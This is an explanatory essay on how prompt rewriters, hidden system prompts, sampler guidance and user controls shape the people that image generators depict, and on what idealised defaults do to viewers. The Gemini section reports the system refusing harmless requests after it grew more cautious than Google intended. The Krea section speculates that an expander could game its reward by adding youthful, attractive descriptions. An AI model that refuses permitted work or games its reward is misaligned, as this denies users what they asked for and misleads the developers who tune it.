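A company can change a generator's default look after training. It can rewrite users' requests with a language model, put hidden instructions before them, or adjust how the sampler turns noise into a picture. These methods leave the image model unchanged but may affect which people and places appear in its pictures.

### What a rewriter adds to a short request

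Suppose a user types "a portrait of a veterinarian" and a language model expands it to "a photo of a smiling veterinarian in her early thirties, wearing pale blue scrubs in a modern clinic, with soft morning light from a large window". The language model has set the sex, age, expression, clothes, room and light, leaving details such as skin tone, build and facial attractiveness to the image model.

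An invented calculation shows how much this can matter. Say the rewriter states an age in 80% of its prompts, and 90% of those ages are young. When a prompt gives no age, the image model draws a young person 60% of the time. The share of young veterinarians that users see is then

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%

If the developers retrain the image model to draw young people 40% of the time, the share of young people falls only to 80%, because most of the default comes from the language model, which the retraining does not change.

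In *Aligned but Stereotypical*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) found that language models do add such details. They asked a small version of Alibaba's Qwen to expand 256 prompts that named only an occupation, such as "a botanist", and the expanded prompts often contained words like "his", "woman" or "late 40s".

Rewriting a prompt with a language model does not always change the pictures much. Dinkar and colleagues compared images made from the original requests with images made from a language model's descriptions, and raters saw no significant difference in age, skin tone, sexualisation or the look of a beauty filter. But the original requests already named a trait, so the language model had less to invent than it would for a prompt like "a botanist".

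### DALL·E 3 and its hidden instructions

DALL·E 3, which OpenAI connected to ChatGPT in 2023, is the best-documented case. GPT-4 wrote the prompts, and OpenAI tuned it to fill in details when a request was vague. In the early trial, most of the people pictured were White, young and female. OpenAI then rewrote the system prompt, the hidden instructions to GPT-4, so that the image prompts would describe a wider range of people.

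The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* prints what appear to be OpenAI's hidden instructions to ChatGPT for using DALL-E 3. Users could get the text by asking ChatGPT, which gave the same wording to different accounts, but OpenAI had not confirmed that it was genuine. The instructions require ChatGPT to state each person's descent and gender, and to avoid giving everyone in an occupation the same gender or race. They also require it to translate prompts into English, which can remove a clue about where the user expects the scene to be set.

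OpenAI tested whether several setups added race and gender to the prompts that needed them. The scores combine several sub-tasks and are meaningful only in comparison with each other.

| Second rewriting step | Original system prompt | Tuned system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 77.1 |

The company launched the version that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and user experience. That version scored 3.2 points above the worst setup, while the best setup scored 16.3 points above it. A second rewriting step improved the score far more than the new instructions did, but it required another language model call for every request.

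Rewriting also introduced errors. In one of OpenAI's examples, it added "a middle-aged Filipino man" and a young White woman with freckles to a scene about tiny potato kings. A word describing a person can also change the rest of the picture. When OpenAI added "Japanese" to a description of an old man reading in a park, the blurred park behind him changed too.

The same document acknowledges that DALL·E 3 by default draws people who match "stereotypical and conventional ideals of beauty", and warns that such pictures can make viewers dissatisfied with their bodies, but it describes no remedy for this. The fix covered race and gender, and the text The Decoder printed contains no rule about age or attractiveness.

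The rewriter may have contributed to the problem. One of OpenAI's examples of an unrealistic ideal comes from a prompt for "a person with a fit and healthy body type, olive skin". The prompt reads more like a language model's expansion than something a user would type, although OpenAI does not say who wrote it.

### What OpenAI has published since

In March 2025, OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT with 4o image generation, which is part of GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the two systems on requests such as "a doctor" and "a happy person", with 20 images per prompt. These are the results for pictures of individuals.

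| | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Black people | 0% | 19% |
| People with light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that produced more than one gender | 35% | 46% |

The range of races and skin tones widened considerably, but the default gender changed little. For 54% of the prompts, all 20 of the new system's images showed the same gender. The company also reports an average entropy of 0.27 for gender, whereas it would be 0.74 if every prompt matched the overall 79–21 split. Some prompts must therefore produce almost only men and others almost only women, which the overall percentage doesn't show.

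The 86% for DALL·E 3 is not comparable with the mostly female pictures of the early trial, which seem to contradict it. The trial covered whatever users requested, while the later test used a fixed set of prompts. It is more surprising that 90% of DALL·E 3's people were still White after OpenAI had told ChatGPT to vary their descent. The instructions may have changed by 2025, or ChatGPT may often have ignored them.

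OpenAI planned to improve the balance by adding more diverse examples to the later stages of training. It also hoped eventually to adapt the defaults to each user's location. The addendum contains no results for age, body type or attractiveness.

The company's newer documents no longer cover representation. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, the product name of GPT Image 2, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) report how often the systems produce forbidden content, such as sexual or extremist images, but give no figures on the sex, race, age or looks of the people in ordinary pictures. ChatGPT Images 2.0 also gained a thinking mode that researches and elaborates "a basic prompt" before drawing it, so a language model probably determines more of the picture now than it did in 2023.

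### Gemini in February 2024

Google's attempt to diversify the people in its pictures failed publicly. In early February 2024, the company added image generation to its Gemini app, using the Imagen 2 model. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, as Gizmodo (2024) reported, and complaining that Gemini seemed to refuse to draw White people. Google stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people on February 22, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

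A day later, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. He said Google had also tuned it to show a range of people when someone asks for football players or a person walking a dog, because Gemini has users all over the world. A request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", he said, should still have produced exactly that.

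Raghavan blamed two errors. Google had not allowed for requests for images that clearly should not show a range of people. Gemini had also become much more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused harmless requests, wrongly treating them as sensitive. He wrote that Google never wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group.

The first error is easy to make because a historical request can look just like an underspecified one. Neither "a soldier in the German army in 1943" nor "a soldier" mentions race, so the system can treat them differently only if it has the relevant historical information and detects that it applies. Raghavan does not say whether Google had changed the image model itself or the instructions for rewriting prompts.

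Google promised extensive testing before it would let users generate pictures of people again. In a staff memo quoted by Michigan Public (2024), chief executive Sundar Pichai also announced structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process, and more evaluation and adversarial testing. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* describes a later version of this process, in which specialised teams outside the development team test how the model represents people.

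None of these statements specifies what range of people Gemini should show. Balestri's audit in January 2026 found that a newer Google model generated images of almost only White people, so any diversification of plain requests was weak or absent at that time.

OpenAI has tested for the same kind of mistake. It uses prompts such as "the founding fathers", where the people shown should match the historical record, and measures how often they do. DALL·E 3 passed 92% of the time and 4o image generation 97%.

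### Instructions that adapt to the request

A fixed instruction to diversify may do too much for one request and too little for another. Some researchers therefore have a language model consider each request separately. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025), ChatGPT and Claude rewrote prompts for Flux and Stable Diffusion, and the pictures became much more varied. They rarely departed from short requests but often departed from detailed ones, so a rewriter should probably leave detailed prompts alone.

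Park and colleagues studied hidden instructions in open models. In Qwen-Image and SANA 1.5, a language model reads the user's prompt and passes its internal numbers to the image generator, without writing a new prompt. A system prompt placed before the user's words changes those numbers.

Their method, FairPro, has the language model identify stereotypes that a request might trigger, then write a new system prompt for that request. If the user asks for "a female data engineer", the engineer should remain a woman, but her age, ethnicity and appearance can vary. The table shows bias scores for plain occupations, from 0 (all groups appear equally often) to 1 (maximum imbalance).

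| Instructions | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Rewritten user prompt, developer's system prompt | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

The fixed fairness instruction made both models slightly more biased. Removing the developer's system prompt helped only a little, so most of the bias must come from elsewhere in these models. FairPro worked best but still left large imbalances.

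FairPro also had very little effect on age. Across all 1,024 prompts, it lowered SANA's gender score from 0.906 to 0.771, but its age score only from 0.946 to 0.933. Equal shares of every age group are an odd target for pictures of people at work, so the team repeated the test with three age bands for adults. In that test, Qwen-Image's age score fell by only 0.001.

Park and colleagues also conclude that generators with a built-in language model are more biased than those without one. The evidence for this is weaker, because the models they compared differ in training data and in many other ways. The ranking also depends on which program classifies the pictures. When GPT-4o classified them, FLUX.1 Kontext, which has no built-in language model, scored as more biased (0.886) than SANA, which has one (0.859).

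### How guidance exaggerates what is typical

Even if nobody changes the prompt, the sampler's guidance scale w can shift the default. The method is called classifier-free guidance. In an ideal form, it draws each image x with a probability proportional to

p(x) · p(prompt | x)^w

Here p(x) is how common the image is regardless of the prompt, and p(prompt | x) is how likely such an image is to have the prompt as its caption. When w is 1, this is the distribution the model learned in training. A larger w gives more weight to images typical of the prompt.

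Suppose two looks are equally common overall, but one is 1.3 times as typical of the word "veterinarian".

| Guidance scale w | Weight of the more typical look | Its share of the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 57% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 5 | 3.7 | 79% |
| 10 | 13.8 | 93% |

At w = 5, a slight tendency in the captions becomes a strong default. The method can also turn the more common look into the less common one. If the less typical look made up 60% of all images, it would still be in the majority at w = 1, with 54%, but would drop to 29% at w = 5.

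Guidance can also magnify the effect of uneven captions. In the earlier example of 1,000 portraits, where most captions for women over 60 included the word "elderly", those women made up 6.7% of the responses to "a woman" at w = 1. Under the formula, their share falls to 1.2% at w = 2 and to less than 0.01% at w = 5. Real samplers follow the formula only roughly, so the actual drop would probably be smaller.

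Users of some models can also enter a negative prompt, a list of things the picture should not contain. The sampler then steers away from that list, and the formula becomes

p(x) · p(prompt | x)^w / p(negative prompt | x)^(w − 1)

Dinkar and colleagues point out that developers themselves recommend such lists. The list for one photorealistic version of Stable Diffusion includes "ugly" alongside faults such as malformed limbs. If a kind of face is 1.3 times as typical of the word "ugly", the formula divides its weight by about 2.9 at w = 5. A user who only wants the right number of fingers may paste in the whole list and lose unusual faces.

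OpenAI used a related method to reduce unrequested sexual content in DALL·E 3. Even a prompt about a person enjoying a picnic had sometimes produced suggestive pictures. When a classifier detected one, the system ran the prompt again and used the classifier to steer the sampler away from such images. On a set of prompts chosen to provoke the problem, the rate of unrequested sexual images fell to 0.7%.

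### Controls that users can change

Midjourney gives its users several ways to change the default look. Its stylize setting runs from 0 to 1,000 and defaults to 100, and higher values apply more of the model's own style. Raw mode reduces the automatic beautification. Neither setting makes the pictures neutral, and Simonen and colleagues still got painterly pictures with stylize set to zero.

Midjourney's personalisation learns from a user's choices between pairs of images and moves the default look towards that person's taste. Version 7, from 2025, turns it on by default once the user has rated enough pairs. This avoids averaging everyone's preferences, but users can choose only among the pictures Midjourney shows them. If nearly all the people in those pictures are young and good-looking, users' choices reveal little about whether they would have liked pictures of older or more ordinary-looking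 people.

Krea 2 has a prompt expander, which turns a short request into the kind of long caption that the image model was trained on. To train the expander, Lee and colleagues had a language model shorten detailed captions into casual requests that left out most of the visual details. The expander then learned to turn those requests back into detailed captions. The team gave it extra examples of artistic images and a slight bias towards photography for requests that call for realism.

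The team then trained the expander with reinforcement learning. The expander wrote a prompt, Krea 2 generated a picture from it, and reward models scored the picture. Other checks tested whether the prompt was faithful to the request and contained nothing clearly uncalled for. An expander trained only to maximise these scores can settle on one safe "house style", so the team also rewarded it for variety among pictures from the same request. They tried reducing this reward during training, but the pictures soon became too similar again, so they kept it to the end.

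This training could pass the preference models' biases on to the language model. If a reward model scores young, attractive faces higher, an expander can raise its score by writing "a young woman with delicate features". A faithfulness check may not penalize this, because the description still fits a request for "a woman". The reward for variety may not prevent it either, since pictures can differ in style, pose and background while showing similar people. Lee and colleagues don't report the age or looks of the people in the expanded prompts.

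### Compared with retraining

Changing a system prompt costs almost nothing. FairPro adds about 1.6 seconds of computing per image, which makes Qwen-Image 5% slower and the much faster SANA 23% slower. For a service that makes a billion images, that adds up to about 50 years of computing time. Retraining is expensive at the start but adds nothing to the cost of each image, so it could be cheaper at that scale.

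A company can also undo a bad instruction within minutes. It can return a retrained model to an earlier version too, but then it loses every other improvement made since. Easy editing is a problem for auditors, because a company can change the instructions the day after an audit without telling anyone.

Users normally don't see the hidden text. The instructions that The Decoder printed told ChatGPT not to list its rewritten descriptions in the conversation. But once someone extracts such a text, anyone can read it and notice, for example, that it mentions descent and gender but not age. By contrast, nobody can find a preference for smooth skin by reading the billions of numbers in an image model.

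Rewriting works only as far as the image model follows the new prompt. The rewritten prompt can specify a plain-looking 60-year-old veterinarian with deep wrinkles, but a model that developers have tuned heavily for attractive faces may still smooth the skin. To get that face reliably, the developers would have to retrain the image model.

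## What idealised defaults do to viewers and to people who do not fit them

Changing a default takes work and can go wrong, as Google found in 2024. Whether it is worthwhile depends partly on how idealised pictures affect the people who see them, and people who look nothing like the ones shown. There is little direct evidence on this, and most of it dates from 2026.

### Judging real job candidates after generated ones

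After auditing the generators, Alvero and colleagues ran a preregistered hiring experiment. They asked 570 US adults to assess applicants for a job as a customer success associate. All participants first rated the same four candidates, which showed how strict each participant was. The team then randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group saw eight profiles with ordinary photographs, another saw retouched versions of the same photographs, and the third saw eight AI-generated faces. Mixed in with these eight profiles, every group also rated the same twelve candidates with real, unedited photographs. The written qualifications did not differ between groups.

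The table shows how each group rated those twelve candidates.

| | Group that saw ordinary photographs | Group that saw retouched photographs | Group that saw generated faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hireability (1 to 7) | 5.26 | 5.26 | 5.07 |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 5.22 | 5.23 | 5.00 |
| Advanced to interview | 77.4% | 78.2% | 72.5% |

After adjusting for strictness, the team estimates that seeing the generated faces lowered hireability by 0.15 points and trustworthiness by 0.17. These differences are small on a 7-point scale, but the share of candidates turned down rose by about a fifth, from 22.6% to 27.5%. The evidence is stronger for trustworthiness (p = 0.007) than for hireability (p = 0.042) or interviews (p = 0.037).

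Ordinary output would probably have a smaller effect. The team deliberately chose generated faces that earlier raters had found very attractive, averaging 5.75 out of 7 against 2.99 for the photographs, a gap of 2.76 points. No generator in the audit averaged more than 5.16, and the average gap across the 23 generators that people rated was 1.14. If the effect shrinks in proportion, typical generated faces would lower trustworthiness ratings by about 0.07 points, which an experiment of this size would usually miss.

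It is also unclear whether attractiveness caused the effect. The generated and photographed faces differed in ethnicity. In a separate test, people recognised these eight generated faces as AI-made 79% of the time, so some participants may have become suspicious of every photograph that followed. But participants rated the profiles with generated faces as slightly more trustworthy than those with ordinary photographs, which counts against that explanation. The effect did not grow as participants saw more generated faces, and it was no stronger immediately after one. A fourth group that saw photographs of equally good-looking real people would help separate the effect of attractiveness from that of artificiality.

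The retouching result doesn't show that retouched photographs are harmless, because the team tested only a mild edit. They smoothed and brightened the skin, imitating a one-tap feature in the photo app Facetune, and calibrated the change to raise the SCUT scorer's rating by 0.127 points on a 5-point scale. Replacing the faces with very attractive ones was a far stronger treatment.

### Good looks and good character

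In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested whether image generators draw better-looking people when a prompt describes their character more favourably but doesn't mention their looks. They made 26,400 faces with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium, using prompts such as "Front photo of a trustworthy Black woman". The traits were happy, intelligent, sociable and trustworthy, along with their opposites. The researchers also requested "attractive" and "unattractive" faces, and faces with no trait.

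They converted each face into an embedding and calculated

L = average distance to "unattractive" faces − average distance to "attractive" faces

If the "trustworthy" faces are on average 0.9 from the unattractive faces and 0.7 from the attractive ones, L is 0.2. A positive L means the trustworthy faces look more like the faces the model draws when asked for attractive people than those it draws when asked for unattractive people. L was positive for positive traits and negative for negative traits among women and men in all three racial groups tested. The only exception was sociable Asian men, for whom the result was not significant.

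Nobody rated how attractive these faces were, so L measures only attractiveness as the models depict it. Part of the link may come from expression, since people in both "happy" and "attractive" portraits probably smile a lot. But positive traits also generally produced younger faces, and in the newer model "unhappy" women looked older and less groomed and wore no make-up.

When the prompt named no trait, the newer model also generated women's faces that were closer to its attractive faces. CLIP embeddings showed this shift only for women, but embeddings from a face-recognition model also showed it for White and Black men. Some of these shifts are tiny despite extremely low p-values. The team compared every face in one set with every face in another, so two sets of 200 faces give 40,000 comparisons that are far from independent.

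Doh and colleagues then ran the faces through three programs that guess a person's gender. The table shows how often each program's guess matched the prompt.

| Program | Generator | Men, no trait | Women, no trait | "Unhappy" women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsightFace | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 87.5% | 80.9% | 28.5% |
| InsightFace | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 89.8% | 83.0% | 12.3% |
| DeepFace | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 99.6% | 51.1% | 11.3% |
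| DeepFace | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 100% | 76.5% | 9.7% |
| FairFace | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 98.9% | 96.8% | 91.3% |
| FairFace | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 100% | 99.8% | At least 88.7% |

InsightFace correctly identified the gender of "unhappy" Black women from the newer generator 1% of the time. The generators may sometimes have drawn a masculine face when asked for an unhappy woman, but FairFace's results suggest that most of the faces were recognisable as women. Many of the "unhappy" faces were caricatures, so these error rates can't be applied to photographs of real women. The results do show that some software can find it harder to classify a woman who doesn't look cheerful and groomed. They also cast some doubt on audits that rely on DeepFace, including Balestri's, because DeepFace may have counted some women as men.

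### Body dissatisfaction

Psychologists have studied idealised pictures for decades, mostly with photographs of thin women. In older meta-analyses, the average effect on women's body image was around 0.3 standard deviations. At that size, the average woman who has just seen such pictures is more dissatisfied with her body than about 62% of women who have not.

Generated pictures of people seem to have a similar effect. *Psychology experiment compares how real and computer-generated influencers affect women across adulthood* (Dolan, 2026) describes a preregistered experiment by Hangrui Tian, Jennifer Harriger and colleagues with 303 American women aged 18 to 74. The team matched Instagram pictures of AI-generated influencers with pictures of real influencers who had similar colouring and poses and showed a similar amount of skin. One group of women saw the AI-generated influencers, another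 saw the real ones, and a third saw houses and rooms. Both kinds of influencer left women modestly more dissatisfied with their bodies than the buildings did. Neither kind changed women's interest in cosmetic surgery or their satisfaction with their faces, and age made little difference to how women responded to the two kinds.

Earlier comparisons of real and virtual influencers conflict. A 2023 experiment found that real influencers caused more appearance anxiety than virtual ones, but it used only one influencer of each kind and told participants which was computer-generated. Another 2023 study found that virtual influencers harmed well-being at least as much as real ones.

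Telling viewers that a picture is AI-generated may not help. In *Filtering Trust* (2026), 296 women who regularly use social media rated ten AI-generated pictures of female content creators. Half knew the pictures were AI-generated. Body satisfaction fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. However, every participant saw generated people, so the experiment cannot show how much of the drop came from the pictures and how much from answering questions about their bodies twice. Brooke Bennett, who runs a body-image laboratory at Clemson University, suggested why knowing might not help in Axios' *The body image battle is real in 2026* (2026). A viewer may know that a body is artificial but still worry that other people don't know and will expect her to look like that.

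Disclaimers on retouched photographs have a similar record. According to York University's *Some disclaimers may even harm at-risk women*, a review found that disclaimers did not help in eleven studies, helped in three, and made matters worse in one.

### From a bad moment to lasting harm

Nearly all these experiments measure how people feel minutes after seeing the pictures. Some also push participants to compare themselves with what they see. In *Does Exposure to Thin Ideal Bodies Increase Self-Disgust?* (Rabarbari, 2026), women looked at 15 photographs of thin women for ten seconds each and had to say, for example, whether they would like to have that body. Their dissatisfaction and anxiety rose immediately. Rabarbari calls the results upper-bound estimates of an immediate reaction. Someone scrolling past a generated veterinarian on a clinic's website would probably react less.

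Repeated exposure may change what people want to look like before it changes how they feel about themselves. PsyPost's *Repeatedly viewing underweight women doesn't alter women's body satisfaction* covers a trial in which women repeatedly viewed pictures of underweight bodies. Their body satisfaction did not change reliably, but they tended to make a computer avatar thinner when asked to show their ideal figure. This trial also used photographs, and none of the experiments with generated people described here followed viewers for months, so lasting harm from a generator's defaults is plausible but unproven.

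An average can also hide a larger effect on vulnerable people. In *The impact of appearance-focussed social media and self-objectification on mood*, Heerey (2026) showed short TikTok videos to 323 women and feminine-identifying people. Those with a stronger habit of viewing their own bodies from the outside were more likely to feel worse after videos promoting thinness.

The evidence on children is weaker still. *Impact of artificial intelligence-generated self-images on children's body image development* reports that Mexican children with high exposure to generative AI were less satisfied with their bodies, averaging 2.1 against 3.0 for those with low exposure. But children who are unhappy with their looks may use such tools more. The paper also reports that exposure explains 9% of the variation in satisfaction, while its published averages and standard deviations imply about 17%, a difference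 too large to come from rounding.

Pictures of themselves may affect people more than pictures of strangers do. An experiment covered by The Psychologist found that using a slimming filter had stronger effects than watching someone else use it. Research on this is sparse too. For *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self* (2026), Soman, Mishra and Chakladar searched two databases for studies of how people react to digitally altered versions of themselves, and only eight met their criteria.

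### What generated pictures add to older advertising

Advertisers filled magazines with idealised people long before image generators existed. If a perfume company replaces a photographed model with an equally beautiful generated one, viewers are probably no worse off. Tian and colleagues' experiment supports this, since the two kinds of influencer had similar effects.

The added harm therefore depends on which pictures the generated ones replace. Suppose 40 of every 100 people someone sees in pictures are idealised, and generated people replace 20 of the 100. If all 20 replace professional models, the number stays at 40. If they replace a typical mix of people, and 18 of the 20 generated people are idealised, it rises to 50. The second case seems likely for leaflets, small firms' websites and training materials, which might otherwise have shown the staff. Nobody appears to have measured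 this, so the total effect is uncertain.

More varied pictures could do some good. In *Effects of exposure to body-positive advertising on body image*, adverts promoting acceptance of different bodies improved mood and body satisfaction among young Chinese women. PsyPost's *Fitspiration images harm body image* reports benefits from body-positive content for women and men in an experiment with 998 people aged 18 to 25. But such content delivers an explicit message, and a picture of an ordinary-looking doctor in a leaflet might have no effect without one.

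The setting of an image may affect viewers as well as the bodies in it. In *Designed to Inspire or to Compare?*, Lin and Bi (2026) showed simulated posts by virtual influencers to 174 American women. They found that body shape and visible wealth jointly affected how far the women adopted the ideal shown. A default that places slim people in expensive rooms could therefore have a different effect from one that only makes people slim.

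### Users who want an ordinary person

Idealised defaults also get in the way of people who want something else. In *Artists’ Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*, de Groote and Riccio had ten artists use Stable Diffusion 3 to try to make pictures they expected a generator to get wrong. Each artist described their ideal picture beforehand, talked through their attempts, and could generate up to ten images.

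A games artist who asked for a female AI researcher kept getting polished young White women who seemed to be posing for an advertisement. Adding "No pretty face" did not help. A designer wanted a café owner who looked tired after a long shift. Blonde women often came out smiling and posed, while Gambian and Latin American women looked serious and absorbed in their work. Another artist asked for a gay man with an ordinary body and got muscular, shirtless men, even after he added "fully clothed". He got a clothed man by setting the scene in the mountains in winter.

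Ten artists looking for failures can show what kinds of problem occur, but not how often. They used a model from 2024 through a website that started afresh with every prompt. Some newer generators, such as Nano Banana, are much better at making unpolished pictures when asked. The problem may persist wherever a system optimises its images for a preference score, because this can produce an attractive face even when the user asks for an unattractive one.

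Users who do want beautiful faces can also be dissatisfied if their idea of beauty differs from what the model produces. For *Imagining the Far East* (2025), participants generated 675 pictures of East Asian women and compared them with their own ideals. They were satisfied with 52.7% of the pictures from Midjourney, 49.6% from DALL-E and 14.4% from Stable Diffusion. In some of the pictures that did not satisfy them, the make-up gave the women the bone structure and sexual maturity that Western taste favours.

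Many users will be happy with a flattering default. In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026), 817 US adults rated AI-generated portraits as higher in quality than professional photographs of the same people, although they rated pictures lower when told AI had made them. Even in marketing, though, extremely attractive influencers draw attention but can find it harder to connect with their audience, according to researchers writing in The Independent.

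If people like attractive pictures, those pictures should be easy to get, and they already are. Someone who wants a glamorous café owner can add the word "glamorous" to the prompt, but the designer who wanted a tired one struggled to get the model to draw her. With a plainer default, people who want glamour would need to add only one word, provided the model could still draw both.

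## Who should choose the defaults

An image generator has to give a nurse some apparent age, so it always has a default, whether or not anyone planned it. A company that decides not to change the default keeps the choices that web publishers, raters and engineers made, and hardly any of them were thinking about how a nurse should look.

Developers can let an attribute vary, ask the user about it, or have someone else set it, so they don't have to fix every attribute themselves.

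Research on other kinds of default suggests the choice matters. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe a school canteen that has to put some food first, and call the arrangement of options "choice architecture". Madrian and Shea (2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Participation was 86%, against 49% among comparable employees hired earlier. Most of the automatically enrolled employees kept the contribution rate and investment fund the company had picked.

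People could be even less likely to change an image default than a pension default. An employee can look up the other pension funds, but someone who types "a nurse at work" sees only a finished picture and may never notice that they could have specified the nurse's age. But changing the default takes only a few extra words in the prompt, provided the model follows them.

More capable models will not solve the problem. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success is objective, but does not determine which trade-offs a model should make between values. Even data on the age of every nurse in Kenya and Norway would give a model no reason to treat either country as the standard.

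### Ten pictures of a nurse at work

The possible rules give very different pictures for the prompt "a nurse at work". Suppose 70% of users want the nurse to be a woman, and that 60% want a nurse under 35, 30% want one aged 35 to 54, and 10% want one who is older. Suppose also that in the users' country, 90% of nurses are women, 30% are under 35, 50% are 35 to 54, and 20% are older. These figures are invented, and the last three rows of the table are examples of what particular people might choose.

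| Rule | Women / men | Under 35 / 35–54 / 55 and over | Setting and look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give everyone the majority's favourite | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 / 0 | Bright ward, smooth skin, a smile |
| Follow users' wishes in proportion | 7 / 3 | 6 / 3 / 1 | Mostly bright wards |
| Match the country's nurses | 9 / 1 | 3 / 5 / 2 | Wards, clinics and patients' homes, as in working life |
| Give every group an equal share | 5 / 5 | 4 / 3 / 3 | As many home visits as wards |
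| Follow a developer who likes documentary photography | 8 / 2 | 2 / 6 / 2 | Night shifts, strip lights, visible pores |
| Follow a user who runs a home-care agency in Accra | 7 / 3 | 3 / 6 / 1 | Ghanaian nurses in patients' homes |
| Follow a children's hospital that offers the generator on its website | 8 / 2 | 5 / 4 / 1 | The hospital's own uniform and playroom |

Under the majority rule, the default image of a nurse never shows a man or anyone over 34, although three in ten users wanted a man and four in ten wanted someone over 34.

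### What most users prefer

Developers who tune a generator on pooled choices in effect give people what most of them like. A good argument for this is that users know what they want better than a company does, and a popular default spares the most people the trouble of asking for something else.

But choices between pictures are an imperfect guide to those wishes. Mannering and colleagues found that people tend to rank faces they find attractive higher even when asked to judge image quality. Also, only users and raters make these choices, so a 58-year-old nurse who sees the pictures in her hospital's newsletter has no say in them.

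Even if the votes are accurate, the majority's favourite can be the wrong default, because some wishes are harder to fulfil with a prompt than others. Suppose 70 of 100 users want a glamorous nurse and 30 want an ordinary-looking one. If the default is glamorous, 30 users have to ask for an ordinary-looking nurse, and if the model fails to produce one 40% of the time, 12 of them don't get the picture they want. If the default is ordinary, 70 users have to ask for glamour, but if the model fails to add it only 2% of the time, one or two of them don't get what they want.

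The ordinary default therefore leads to 40 extra requests and prevents about 11 failures. It is the better default if one failure bothers people more than about four extra requests do. If developers trained the model to follow both requests equally well, the majority's favourite would again be the better default, at least for users.

### Matching real nurses

Auditors often compare a model's output with a real population, as Wei and colleagues did using United Nations figures. A company that aimed to match the real population would have a standard it could not easily change to suit its own taste, and its pictures would not mislead a child about who works as a nurse.

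The share of nurses who are women varies by region, which makes it difficult to choose a single default. In a 2019 World Health Organization analysis of 104 countries, women made up 65% of nurses in the African region and 86% in the Americas. A company could use the figures for the user's own country, but a user in Nairobi may be making a leaflet for Glasgow.

It's also debatable whether pictures of nurses should match the sex ratio of working nurses. They should if the aim is accuracy. But a careers service that wants more boys to consider nursing might prefer the sex ratio of the whole population, since pictures that match today's workforce could help to keep it as it is.

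Even if a model matches the workforce overall, a single user may not see that mix. If 10% of nurses are men and the model draws each picture independently, a user who makes four pictures has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of seeing no man. For ten pictures, the chance is still 35%. The model could match the workforce exactly over a million pictures while most of its users saw only women. A service could put one man in every set of four, but then 25% of its nurses would be men, compared with 10% in the workforce.

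For some attributes there is nothing to match. Nobody keeps statistics on how many nurses stand near a window.

### A wide spread of people

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI chose to show a broad range of people when a prompt doesn't specify their identity. The company conceded that this might not match the make-up of "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region". It also warned that rewriting prompts automatically can change their meaning and go against what individual users want. It expected to give users more ways to customise the result.

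The best argument for a wide spread is that a narrow default makes one kind of person the normal case and everyone else a special request. If "a nurse" always produces a young White woman, a Black male nurse has to describe himself to get a picture that looks like him, while a young White female colleague can just type "a nurse".

Some disabled people have suggested something similar. For *"They Only Care to Show Us the Wheelchair"* (2024), Mack, Qadri and colleagues held eight focus groups with 25 disabled people about how image generators depict disability. Participants objected that they kept seeing the same reductive types. They suggested, among other things, that a generator should return several clearly different pictures for one prompt.

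A wide spread still requires a list of groups, and the list affects how often each group appears. With five ethnic groups in equal shares, Asian people appear in 20% of pictures. If the developer splits that group into East, South and Southeast Asian, their share rises to 43%, because three of the seven groups are now Asian. Ten pictures also can't cover every combination, since two sexes, three age bands, five ethnic groups and three body types make 90.

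Developers could avoid exact quotas by setting minimums, such as at least one man and one person over 55 in every ten nurses generated. They would also have to exempt prompts whose context determines who should appear, which Google failed to do when Gemini generated historical soldiers.

### Pluralistic alignment and descriptive scores

Researchers who work on language models disagree in a similar way about whose values a model should reflect. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to serve people who disagree. It can present the range of reasonable answers, take a particular perspective on request, or give different answers in the proportions found in some population. For the nurse, the first would mean a varied set of pictures, the second a model that reliably draws whichever nurse the user describes, and the third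 a woman in nine pictures out of ten.

Taylor and colleagues apply the idea to taste. They think any attempt to express a picture's beauty in a single number will be deeply flawed, so they would prefer descriptive measures, such as how photorealistic a picture is, to a better version of LAION's aesthetic scorer. Developers would then have to state which qualities they favour.

The contest photographs that LAION used to train its scorer provide a precedent. The researchers who collected them in 2012 also grouped similar contests to measure 14 photographic styles, including motion blur and long exposure. Taylor and colleagues point to research suggesting that raters' disagreements can come from their different lives and are not just errors to average away.

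Descriptive measures would give a developer tuning the nurse pictures separate figures for skin smoothness, brightness, background blur and apparent age, which a single score now combines. The developer could then notice much more easily that tuning for "quality" had also lowered the nurses' average age to 26, though someone would still have to decide how old the nurses should be.

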